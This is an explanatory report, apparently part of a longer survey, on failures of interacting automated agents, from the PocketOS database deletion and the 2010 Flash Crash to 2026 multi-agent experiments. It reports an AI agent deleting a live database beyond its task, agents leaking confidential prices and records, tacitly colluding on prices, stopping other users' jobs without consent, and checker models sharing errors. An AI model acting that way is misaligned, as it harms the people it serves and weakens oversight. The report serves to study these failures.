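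Crane argues that Cursor promised more in its marketing than its product delivered. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems, but Crane says PocketOS had only written instructions that the model could fail to follow. The main accounts don't include Cursor's side. ABC News asked the company for comment, but Leib's article includes no reply.

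Cooper said the cause was a "rogue customer AI" that used a token with full permissions to call an old part of the API. In Railway's defence, the platform carried out a valid request, and other customers' programs relied on it to do so. But eight months earlier, Railway had decided that people needed 48 hours to undo the same action in the dashboard, and it had not given programs the same protection. Tom's Hardware read Abdelwahab's reply as an admission of some blame.

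Others blamed PocketOS. In a forum thread opened by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one Railway user wrote that anyone who doesn't keep a key to live systems "in a random file" should be fine, while another wanted keys with a narrower scope. Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the decision to give the agent access to live code. Crane says, though, that the agent was assigned a task in staging and reached the live system only through a token whose permissions PocketOS did not know about. The criticism of PocketOS's backups is harder to answer, because a recent copy kept with another company would have let it recover without Railway's help.

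The agent bears most of the responsibility for the deletion itself, if a program can bear any. Railway is more responsible for the scale of the damage, because a working undo like the one it had already built for the dashboard would have made the deletion a brief interruption, whatever the agent, Cursor or PocketOS had done wrong.

The attackers are the first to blame in the Drift case. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) notes that they did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesloft's share of the blame is difficult to judge, because Google's report does not explain how the attackers obtained the tokens. The affected companies had approved the connection but had little way to check how well Salesloft protected it. Some had also left passwords and keys in their Salesforce records, which made the thefts more dangerous.

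Who is at fault and who pays are separate questions. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring losses caused by AI, describes the PocketOS incident as a layered failure that combined an access token with broad permissions and backups stored beside the data. PocketOS lost data and revenue, and it may also owe the rental firms compensation, depending on its contracts with them.

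## Pricing and trading programs that react to one another

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of an out-of-print biology book on Amazon to $23,698,655.93. Each program read the other's public price and responded to it, which was enough to form a loop. Neither had any access to the other, unlike the coding agent at PocketOS, which had too much access to another company's platform. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another's orders. According to CNNMoney (2010), the fall briefly erased $1 trillion.

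### The $23 million book

The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, recounts how a researcher in his biology lab went to buy a copy and found 15 used ones, from $35.54, and two new ones for more than $1.7 million each. Eisen followed the two prices for over a week and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by the same amount:

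0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a book that starts at $100 costs more than $1,000 after 10 rounds, more than $1 million after 39 and about $23.4 million after 52. Eisen did not see the starting prices, but at one round a day, a climb from $100 would have taken more than seven weeks.

Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it would have needed a margin. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath's program would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook's $127.06, and both would have stopped there. Testing either program alone would have revealed nothing wrong, because the failure came entirely from the interaction between them.

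Prices in a loop like this rise when the product of the programs' responses is greater than one and fall when it is less than one. Neither owner can calculate the product from their own program's response alone. Any markup above about 0.17% by bordeebook was enough to make both prices climb, even though the owner of profnath's program might reasonably have thought that its response of 0.9983 could only push prices down. With a markup of 0.1%, prices would have fallen, but so slowly that halving them would have taken almost 1,000 days. If three sellers follow one another in a ring, the product includes all three responses, so knowing two of them is not enough to calculate it.

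On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The ratio was unchanged, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. The episode did little harm, because nobody had to buy the book and used copies were cheap. Eisen points out that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A cap of $1,000 would have stopped a climb from $100 within ten days. The slow pace also gave people time to notice, whereas a loop with the same combined multiplier and one round a second would go from $100 to $23 million in under a minute.

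### The crash of 6 May 2010

The 2010 crash, usually called the Flash Crash, began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The E-mini trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and each contract was worth about $50,000 at the time.

The official account of the flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a joint report by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes its narrative at length. Investors were already nervous that day, partly because of the European debt crisis, when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares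 it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini has fallen 5.1% and the program has sold about 35,000 contracts; an automatic safeguard pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
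| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier level |

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and hold little for long, were among the first to buy from the fund, but they soon began reselling, often to each other. In the 14 seconds or so before the pause, according to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program responded to the rising volume by selling faster. Its designers had in effect assumed that high volume meant plenty of buyers, which was false when traders were reselling contracts to each other.

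As in the book example, sales keep growing only if the product of the two responses is at least one. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program, which targets 9% of volume, sells 900. If each contract it sells leads to five contracts of trading in the next minute, volume rises to 14,500 and the program's target to 1,305. The product is 0.09 × 5 = 0.45, so sales level off at about 1,640 a minute, roughly 80% more than at the start. If each sale led to 12 contracts of trading, the product would be 1.08, and sales would keep growing until the program had nothing left to sell or the market had no more buyers.

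Other programs carried the fall from futures into shares. Arbitrage traders, who profit from price differences between identical or similar assets, bought the E-mini when it became cheap and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that follows the same index and trades like a share. Meanwhile, buyers were disappearing from the futures market. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

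A CME safeguard called Stop Logic triggered the pause. Many investors leave standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. The safeguard stops trading when a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a percent. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none. It then set a single reopening price by auction, as it does at the start of each day.

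The pause applied only to the futures market. Many shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini began to recover, as stop orders to sell them met very few buyers. Some funds traded at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post without expecting anyone to use them. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) links the extreme price movements to fragmentation, the division of trading in the same security among many venues.

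### Who or what caused the fall

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded from the joint report that "there was no one culprit", and in *Crash Cart* (2010) he also emphasised how quickly arbitrage traders spread the disruption. Others treated the fund's sale as the trigger. The sale was large compared with what fast traders would hold, but its size alone is a poor explanation, because the program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, when the price had stopped falling. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* cites the regulators' finding that the whole sale took only 20 minutes, which means the program sold about 40,000 contracts in the last seven minutes, faster than it had sold during the fall.

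Many people blamed high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this idea with records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how large a position they built up, and classed the 16 most active middlemen as high-frequency traders. Together these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The researchers also measured, second by second, how holdings moved with the price. This relationship did not change significantly during the fall for high-frequency traders, but it did for slower middlemen, classed as market makers.

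Trading behaviour that stays the same can still do harm when market conditions change. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of the selling that took up waiting buy orders, but for 55% of it just before the price dropped a step. In calm markets, this selling only speeds up small price movements. On 6 May, as the price fell further shortly before the pause, the same traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The 2017 version omits that sentence and makes the narrower claim that the traders' pattern of trading stayed the same. Neither version is fully independent of the official account, because the joint report drew partly on an early draft of the paper and all four researchers had worked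 for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in their own paper called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on the links between markets. Normally, arbitrage connects a large seller in one market to buyers in all the others. Menkveld (2017) explains that when arbitrage stops, the seller can reach only the buyers in that market. Yueshen's summary for the business school INSEAD, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, reports that prices for the same securities drifted apart across venues just before the crash, and that the securities whose prices diverged first were also the first to fall. At the widest point, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than others were offering to pay for SPY. Traders normally close gaps of that size almost at once because doing so is profitable.

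Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the break cost the fund, the supposed culprit, between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of its sale. They call their evidence for the broader theory "suggestive", and it comes from a single day. Nanex, a market data company, defended the fund by arguing that its program only posted offers and waited for buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half the program's orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best available price.

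In the joint report, arbitrage spread the selling from futures to shares, while in Menkveld and Yueshen's paper, the absence of arbitrage made the fall worse. These accounts can both be true at different moments. A working link passes some of the selling pressure to other markets, which hurts them a little and helps the seller a good deal. When the link breaks, all the pressure stays in one market. Korkali and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about power grids, where closer coupling can reduce the risk of a cascade.

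### The spoofing case

In 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked alone in London, at the request of the United States. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Many trading programs treat the order book, the public list of waiting orders, as evidence of how much people want to buy and sell. Spoofing exploits this assumption about other traders' orders, because a mass of false sell orders can make the programs predict that prices will fall and so sell.

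The court's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes how Sarao's program kept four to six very large sell orders just above the best asking price. Whenever the market moved, the program repriced them, in half a second on average, so that other traders could see the orders but were unlikely to fill them. Of 19,888 such orders over several years, only 90 were even partly filled. Sarao made at least $9.7 million with this program.

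On 6 May 2010, the program ran for more than four hours and altered its orders over 81,000 times. According to the CFTC's announcement, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program's orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini's book. Sarao admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He also pleaded guilty to criminal charges. In January 2020 he received a year of home detention instead of prison because he had helped the government identify other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

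Sarao was guilty, but how much he contributed to the crash is uncertain. His program's orders left the order book at 2:40 p.m., more than five minutes before the low point. While the program was active, the E-mini fell by an average of slightly more than one tick, its smallest price step, compared with a fall of more than 200 ticks on 6 May. He switched the program on 3,653 times over the years, usually without a crash. False orders could have had more effect on a day when real buyers were scarce, but his admission is weak evidence of this because it was part of a settlement that barred him from publicly disputing the court's findings.

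The evidence points to a large sale that met too few buyers while links between markets were failing. Spoofing probably made matters worse but is unlikely to have been a main cause. How much each factor contributed is still disputed, partly because nobody can test what would have happened that day without one of them.

### Trading halts and price bands

In 2010, US stock exchanges had an automatic halt for the whole market, but it applied only if the Dow Jones index fell by 10%. The Dow fell about 9%, so the halt did not trigger. In June, the exchanges began a trial of halts for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In September, regulators approved clearer rules on which trades the exchanges would cancel after an obvious error.

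In 2013, a system of price bands known as limit up-limit down began to replace the trial. Exchanges reject any trade too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5% for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Like the price cap that the booksellers lacked, a band blocks an absurd price whatever produced it. It would have prevented a sudden trade at 60% below the recent average. A pause does more, because it stops every program in the loop at once and gives slower buyers time to arrive.

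The CME's five-second pause is the best evidence that halts work. The E-mini had been falling for 13 minutes before the pause. It stabilised as soon as trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. In 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues argued for more such pauses rather than taxes or fees on fast trading, which they expected slower investors to end up paying. But this was a single pause, and buyers might have returned without it.

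Trading halts worked less well on 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply at the opening. The exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in fewer than 500 shares and funds. When trading was paused in some of the shares a fund owned, arbitrage traders could not tell what the fund was worth, so many of them held back, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned. The halts had protected each security but weakened the links between them. *Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery*, a paper from the US Office of Financial Research, cites this day and 6 May 2010 as cases where trouble in one kind of asset spread to others.

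Market-wide halts avoid this problem by stopping trading in all shares at once. Regulators lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, and it triggered a halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though prices often kept falling. Those further falls don't mean the halts failed, because the pandemic was real news and a halt is meant to interrupt a loop, not to hold up prices.

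The CME still has its own automatic brake, Velocity Logic, which briefly halts trading when prices move too fast. It operated several times on 9 April 2025, when stock index futures moved rapidly after the US government announced a pause in new tariffs (Interactive Brokers). Short halts have become routine on volatile days, but they have not ended flash crashes. US government bonds had a similar episode in October 2014, as did the pound in October 2016. In 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House, sent from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account, caused US shares to plunge briefly.

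### AI agents that trade and set prices

The programs in the book loop followed fixed rules that a patient observer could work out from the prices. A learning program or a language model is harder to predict because its response to a rival can change as it learns or with the wording of its instructions. The measured results so far come mainly from simulations and provide more evidence about high prices than about crashes.

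Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models, including GPT-4, set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude and they had no way to exchange messages. Seemingly minor changes to their instructions substantially changed how high prices went. Unlike the prices in the book loop, which rose until they were absurd, these stopped at a level that was profitable for the sellers, so a price cap or a halt would not catch them.

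Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji obtained a comparable result in 2025 with simulated traders that learn by trial and error. The traders earned more than they would have in competition, again without communicating. Some had learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. Others had all learned badly in the same way and traded too cautiously to compete. The second group's behavior is a correlated failure, but the traders profited from it at the expense of everyone else in the market.

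In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested whether language models copy other traders. They repeated a classic experiment in which each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what others have done. The models relied on their own hints more than human participants had, which suggests they could make some bubbles less likely. However, the models could be led to copy others when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit. The experiment gave each trader its own hint, whereas real trading agents built on the same model may read the same news and interpret it in the same way.

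Official bodies have warned of risks that go beyond these results. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed reliance on a few AI suppliers and more closely correlated trading among its main concerns. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee added that AI models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to cause it. These risks are plausible, but neither body said it had already observed them in a market.

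Regulators would need detailed records to recognise such a case. Kirilenko and colleagues could study the 2010 Flash Crash in detail because their data linked each trade to an account. The same records would not show which accounts relied on the same AI model, or whether a model or a person had made the decision. Outside researchers may also be unable to check, since the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after the first results on the crash appeared.

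## Experiments with AI agents that act for different parties

In several experiments published in 2026, groups of AI agents exceeded a shared limit even though each agent stayed within its own, or did worse than a single agent doing the whole job. Researchers need such experiments because failures between agents of different organisations rarely leave a complete record. Each side has its own logs, and the cause may be visible only to the other side. Even for the PocketOS deletion, which involved a single agent, the main accounts came from the customer and the hosting platform but not from the maker of the coding agent. Reid and colleagues point out that when several agents are involved, investigators may have to piece together the chain of actions afterwards, and there may be no single faulty step.

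Incident reports also cannot show how often agents fail, because they seldom record how much the agents were used, for example in hours or tasks, as Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) explain in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. In an experiment, researchers can keep every agent's messages and files, repeat a task many times and change one condition at a time.

### Agents with private files

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents acting for different parties had to work together on a task that none could finish alone. Each agent ran in its own sealed environment with private documents, credentials and instructions. It could find other agents in a directory and message them, but it could not open their files. The 488 scenarios ranged from legal work, where the agents' interests matched, to contract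 negotiations, where they conflicted. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Grok 4.6.

The researchers assessed each run at three levels: what the environment recorded, such as the commands an agent ran; whether the finished document or record was correct; and how each agent treated the others, given the interests of the party it acted for. A run can pass at one level and fail at another. In a lease negotiation, the seller's agent filed a correct contract that passed every check of the outcome, but it also told the buyer's agent the seller's lowest acceptable price, $350,000, despite instructions to keep it secret.

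The study sorts the failures into 20 types. The scenarios were meant to reveal failures rather than measure their rates, so the study does not rank the types by frequency. Two patterns, however, appeared with every model.

Agents often failed to ask for what they lacked. Whether they contacted another agent depended mainly on whether the task named what that agent had. In one case, an agent had to review a fee letter for a loan but did not have the accompanying commitment letter. It reported that the commitment letter was unavailable, although another agent in the directory had it and would have provided it if asked.

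Agents also accepted each other's factual claims. The researchers found no run in which an agent checked one against a source. One team had to report the result of a football match, and only one of its agents could reach the web. When its browsing tool failed, that agent told the others it had no web access. It never tried to reach the web with an ordinary command, which would probably have worked, and the team failed the task.

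Noticing a contradiction did not always help. A shopper's agent wanted eight tents, and the merchant's agent claimed that only two were left, though the merchant had 40 in stock. The shopper's agent pointed out that the merchant's public shipping records contradicted the claim, but then it backed down and bought nothing.

Checks did happen when the system required them. In one software release, an automatic comparison rejected the first version, and the agents kept revising it until it passed.

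It is striking that no agent re-checked a claim in so many runs, but automated tools did much of the sorting and may have missed cases of re-checking. The study also cannot fully separate the effect of each model from the effect of the agent software it ran in.

### Separate limits and a joint cap

Agents can break a shared rule even when each one follows its own rules. Suppose three purchasing agents may each approve payments of up to $10,000, and their project has a cap of $25,000. If each approves one payment of $9,000, every payment is within the agent's limit, but the total of $27,000 exceeds the project's cap. Checking each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

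Individual limits guarantee that total spending stays within the cap only if they add up to no more than the cap. With three agents making one payment each, each limit would be about $8,333. But this would block a $9,000 payment even if the other two agents had spent nothing. A shared running total is more flexible, but every agent has to check it and stop when it reaches the cap. Two agents that read the total at the same moment could still overspend.

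Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated workplaces to study failures of this kind between agents in one organisation. In the first, five customer service agents dealt with successive complaints from one customer. Each could pay up to $20 in compensation, but the company allowed only $40 per customer each quarter. In 47 of 60 runs (78%), the agents together exceeded the cap although every payment was within the $20 limit.

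The problem also occurred when agents knew the total. In one run, payments had reached $40 when the billing agent read the total and paid another $10. The next agent read the new total of $50 and paid $15, bringing it to $65.

The experiment's setup strongly encouraged overspending. The cap appeared only in a staff handbook that the agents had to search, and no software enforced it. Checking past payments took six minutes of simulated time, while the target for handling a complaint was six to ten minutes. Paying a customer also raised a satisfaction score that some agents had as a goal. The failure rate ranged from 33% to 100% across ten models, with only six runs per model. A payment system that blocked spending above $40 would prevent the problem, so the 78% figure is a poor guide to ordinary workplaces. The experiment is better evidence that agents may break a joint limit even when they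 can see the running total.

### Lost meaning, leaks and misrouted work

The other EAIR workplaces test rules that depend on what one role passes to another. Each test used ten models.

| Workplace | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer compensation | Agents together exceeded the cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Discount request | The email to the customer misstated the request's status | 38 of 150 (25%) |
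| Confidential records | Restricted information reached an employee | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Contract review | The contract went to a reviewer without the company's policies | 149 of 240 (62%) |
| Outage report | A reviewer repeated a powerful executive's false explanation | 24 of 120 (20%) |

In the discount test, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee, which had the authority to approve it, had not received a request. Agents then turned a transcript of the discussion into summaries, a sales record, a forecast and an email to the customer. About 94% of the first summaries did not convey that the manager's support was tentative. The sales record had a status field with only four options, none of which fitted, and a note limited to 200 characters. Later steps caught many of the errors, but a quarter of runs still ended with an email that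 was wrong about whether the discount had been approved or even requested.

A structured message helps only if its fields can express what the sender knows. The booking agent in Reid and colleagues' hypothetical example went wrong because it received free text instead of a form, but in the discount test the form was part of the problem.

In the records test, an employee's assistant put a legitimate planning question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist could read the whole record, while the employee was allowed to see only part of it, so the specialist was a potential confused deputy. It had a channel for asking what the employee was entitled to see, but it did not ask in any of the 90 runs. Some restricted details leaked more often than others. In the 30 human resources runs, the employee never learned a colleague's pay but learned the colleague's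 performance rating in 21.

In the contract test, only one of three reviewers could open the company policies needed to spot the main defect. An agent chose a reviewer based on the reviewers' descriptions of their own skills, and usually picked one of the two without access. Of the changes the researchers tried, relaxing the deadline reduced these errors the most.

The outage test measured deference. A simulated colleague blamed an outside supplier for an outage, although the company's logs showed that an internal change had caused it. Reviewers repeated the false explanation in 20% of runs when the colleague was a vice-president with power over them, compared with 1.7% when the colleague was an intern. Another 48 runs suggested that the power mattered more than the title, but 48 runs are too few to be sure.

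Ma and colleagues then used AI agents to diagnose the failures and redesign the workflows. In 100 new runs with one model, the original failures occurred only three times, all in the discount test. One repair passed the employee's permissions to the specialist along with the question. The model did not change, so the success of the repairs suggests that the handoffs were a large part of the problem. But new audits of the repaired workflows revealed 30 other problems.

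### One agent for each person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines agents that serve different users who share a limited resource. It compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, with a team in which each user has their own agent and the agents can message each other. In a "silent team", the agents are separate but can't message each other directly. The experiments covered 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs of each, and used up to five models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Qwen3.8-max.

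In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget that could not cover all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result. With Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, the team 30% and the silent team 7%. With Sonnet 5, they scored 32%, 12% and 2%.

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group can do well overall even when some of its members are treated badly.

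In another setting, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of the completed team runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request. But under the interface contract between the agents, messages did not reach an agent mid-turn, and the ordering agent could see the request when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs.

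The researchers tested this explanation by rerunning failed orders. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

More communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic, where agents for urgent patients had to find appointments in a full calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases when agents could not message each other directly and 70% when they could. Without direct messages, agents could still communicate through notes in patients' shared records.

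The coordinator sees every user's request in one place, an advantage that real organisations might not allow. Two companies with trade secrets, for example, would be unlikely to share one agent. The coordinator is therefore most useful as a baseline for measuring how much worse separate agents do. The researchers scored the outcomes directly from the logs, but some of the behavioural findings rest on the judgement of Claude models, which the researchers did not compare with human judgement.

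### Diffusion of responsibility

The idle agents in large teams resemble bystanders at an accident. People tend to do less when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in teams of AI agents with a shared goal. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, and tested five Claude models in about 30 runs per arrangement.

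One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program that met the first goal had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least

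(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to trade safety against cost, and teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So an operator can't predict how safely a team will behave from the model's general ability or its results on one other task.

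Programmers in a team tended to keep to their own part of the work. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to find that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had found it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but not proof, because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to the result of each run, and the link was much weaker on the news task.

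The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file. On the sepsis task, the document alone raised the team's score by 15 points, the lead alone by 26, and the two together by 32. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, perhaps because each could still rely on seven others.

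Paliskara and colleagues also found that appointing a lead agent improved how agents used the shared computing budget, where nobody had been setting priorities. But letting only the lead check out group orders made almost no difference, presumably because the lead could still order before reading its messages. A lead can take responsibility for decisions that nobody else is making, but it does not fix delays in communication. When agents come from separate organisations, there may also be nobody with the authority to appoint a lead, so the problem is partly one of governance.

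### Shared mistakes

Having one agent check another's work is a useful safeguard only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as mentioned earlier, while choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

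Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Part of the agreement may arise because some wrong answers are easier to mistake for correct ones, as they are for people. Whatever the reason, a model used to check another's answers won't catch an error that it makes too.

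To see the effect, suppose that an agent and its checker each get 10% of cases wrong, and that the checker approves any answer that matches its own. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If they also choose at random among three wrong options, they agree on a wrong answer in about 0.33%. Now suppose that the checker is wrong in half of the cases that the agent gets wrong, and that their wrong answers match 60% of the time. The share of cases in which the checker approves a wrong answer is then

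0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3%

That is nine times as high, although neither model has become less accurate.

A checker can also reject good work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader and too low for more accurate ones. They also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the agreement among rankings is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should rank low with every employer.

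Voting among models has the same weakness. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three older models decide how bets on real events should be settled. Each was right about 82% of the time. With independent errors, a majority vote would be right in

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 91%

of cases, a gain of about 9 points, but the actual gain was 1 point. The models often failed together because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous or misleading. In a separate test by McDonnell and colleagues, described in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), three agents that sorted cases made joint errors 3.5 times as often as independent agents would have. More than half of all errors occurred when the agents agreed, so agreement was a poor sign that an answer was right.

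Even a large group of models can all fail on the same task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, and every model failed on the same 17. That is about twice as many as predicted from how often pairs of models fail together, so testing models in pairs can understate the risk that all of them fail at once. But 17 problems is a small sample, and mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

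*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a model's provider and design as weak signs of independence, so choosing models from different companies is only a partial solution. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that a chain of checkers cannot repair an error they all share. A check that doesn't rely on a language model, like the automatic comparison in the software release, is less likely to share the agents' errors.

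Agents can also fail together by making the same sensible choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents each had to choose between two resources without seeing the others' choices. One resource had room for six jobs and the other for two. After learning that a job had succeeded at the larger one, all nine agents chose it in each of 24 trials with a Claude Haiku model. They completed six jobs and left the smaller resource unused. If each agent had chosen the smaller one with a probability of one in four, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average. Unlike the pricing programs on Amazon, which went wrong by reacting to each other, these agents failed because they were alike.

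### What has changed since 2025

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier list of failures that is still a common point of comparison. It sorts 14 types, drawn from recorded runs of seven agent systems, into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents and weak checking of results. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared their own 20 types with this list and found that seven had no counterpart, including one in which two parties file records that contradict each other. These additions come mostly from studying agents that act for different parties and hold private information, which the earlier list did not cover, so they are not evidence that newer models fail in new ways.

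*CLI-Universe* (2026) offers better evidence about the models. It sorted failures on command-line tasks into nine types that closely resemble those of Cemri and colleagues. Repeating the same step accounted for at most 7% of failures among the leading models, compared with 23% for a smaller model. The leading models failed mostly in checking their work. Claude Opus tended to check too weakly, while GPT more often skipped the check or did it wrongly. The study tested single agents, so the comparison is indirect, but this result fits the lack of checking that Shekkizhar and colleagues saw between agents.

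Greater ability has not clearly made teams safer, as Mythos Preview's mixed results in the tests by Srinivasan and colleagues show.

### Where several agents did better

Several agents can outperform one, especially if they share a goal and can divide the work. Paliskara and colleagues cite OpenAI's use of a large number of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also cite Shen and colleagues (2026), whose simulated consulting and software firms were more effective than single agents but less aligned. The benefit depends on the task. Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025), whom they also cite, tested 260 configurations and found that coordination reduced accuracy on tasks whose steps must be done in order.

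With better instructions, teams in *Worse Together* also beat the coordinator. In the software release setting, four users each wanted a change included before a deadline, but there wasn't enough capacity to test all four. The improved team had a lead, knew the order of priority and dropped the least important change. In the clinic setting, agents had new instructions not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending a call.

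| Setting | Model | Coordinator | Team | Team with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
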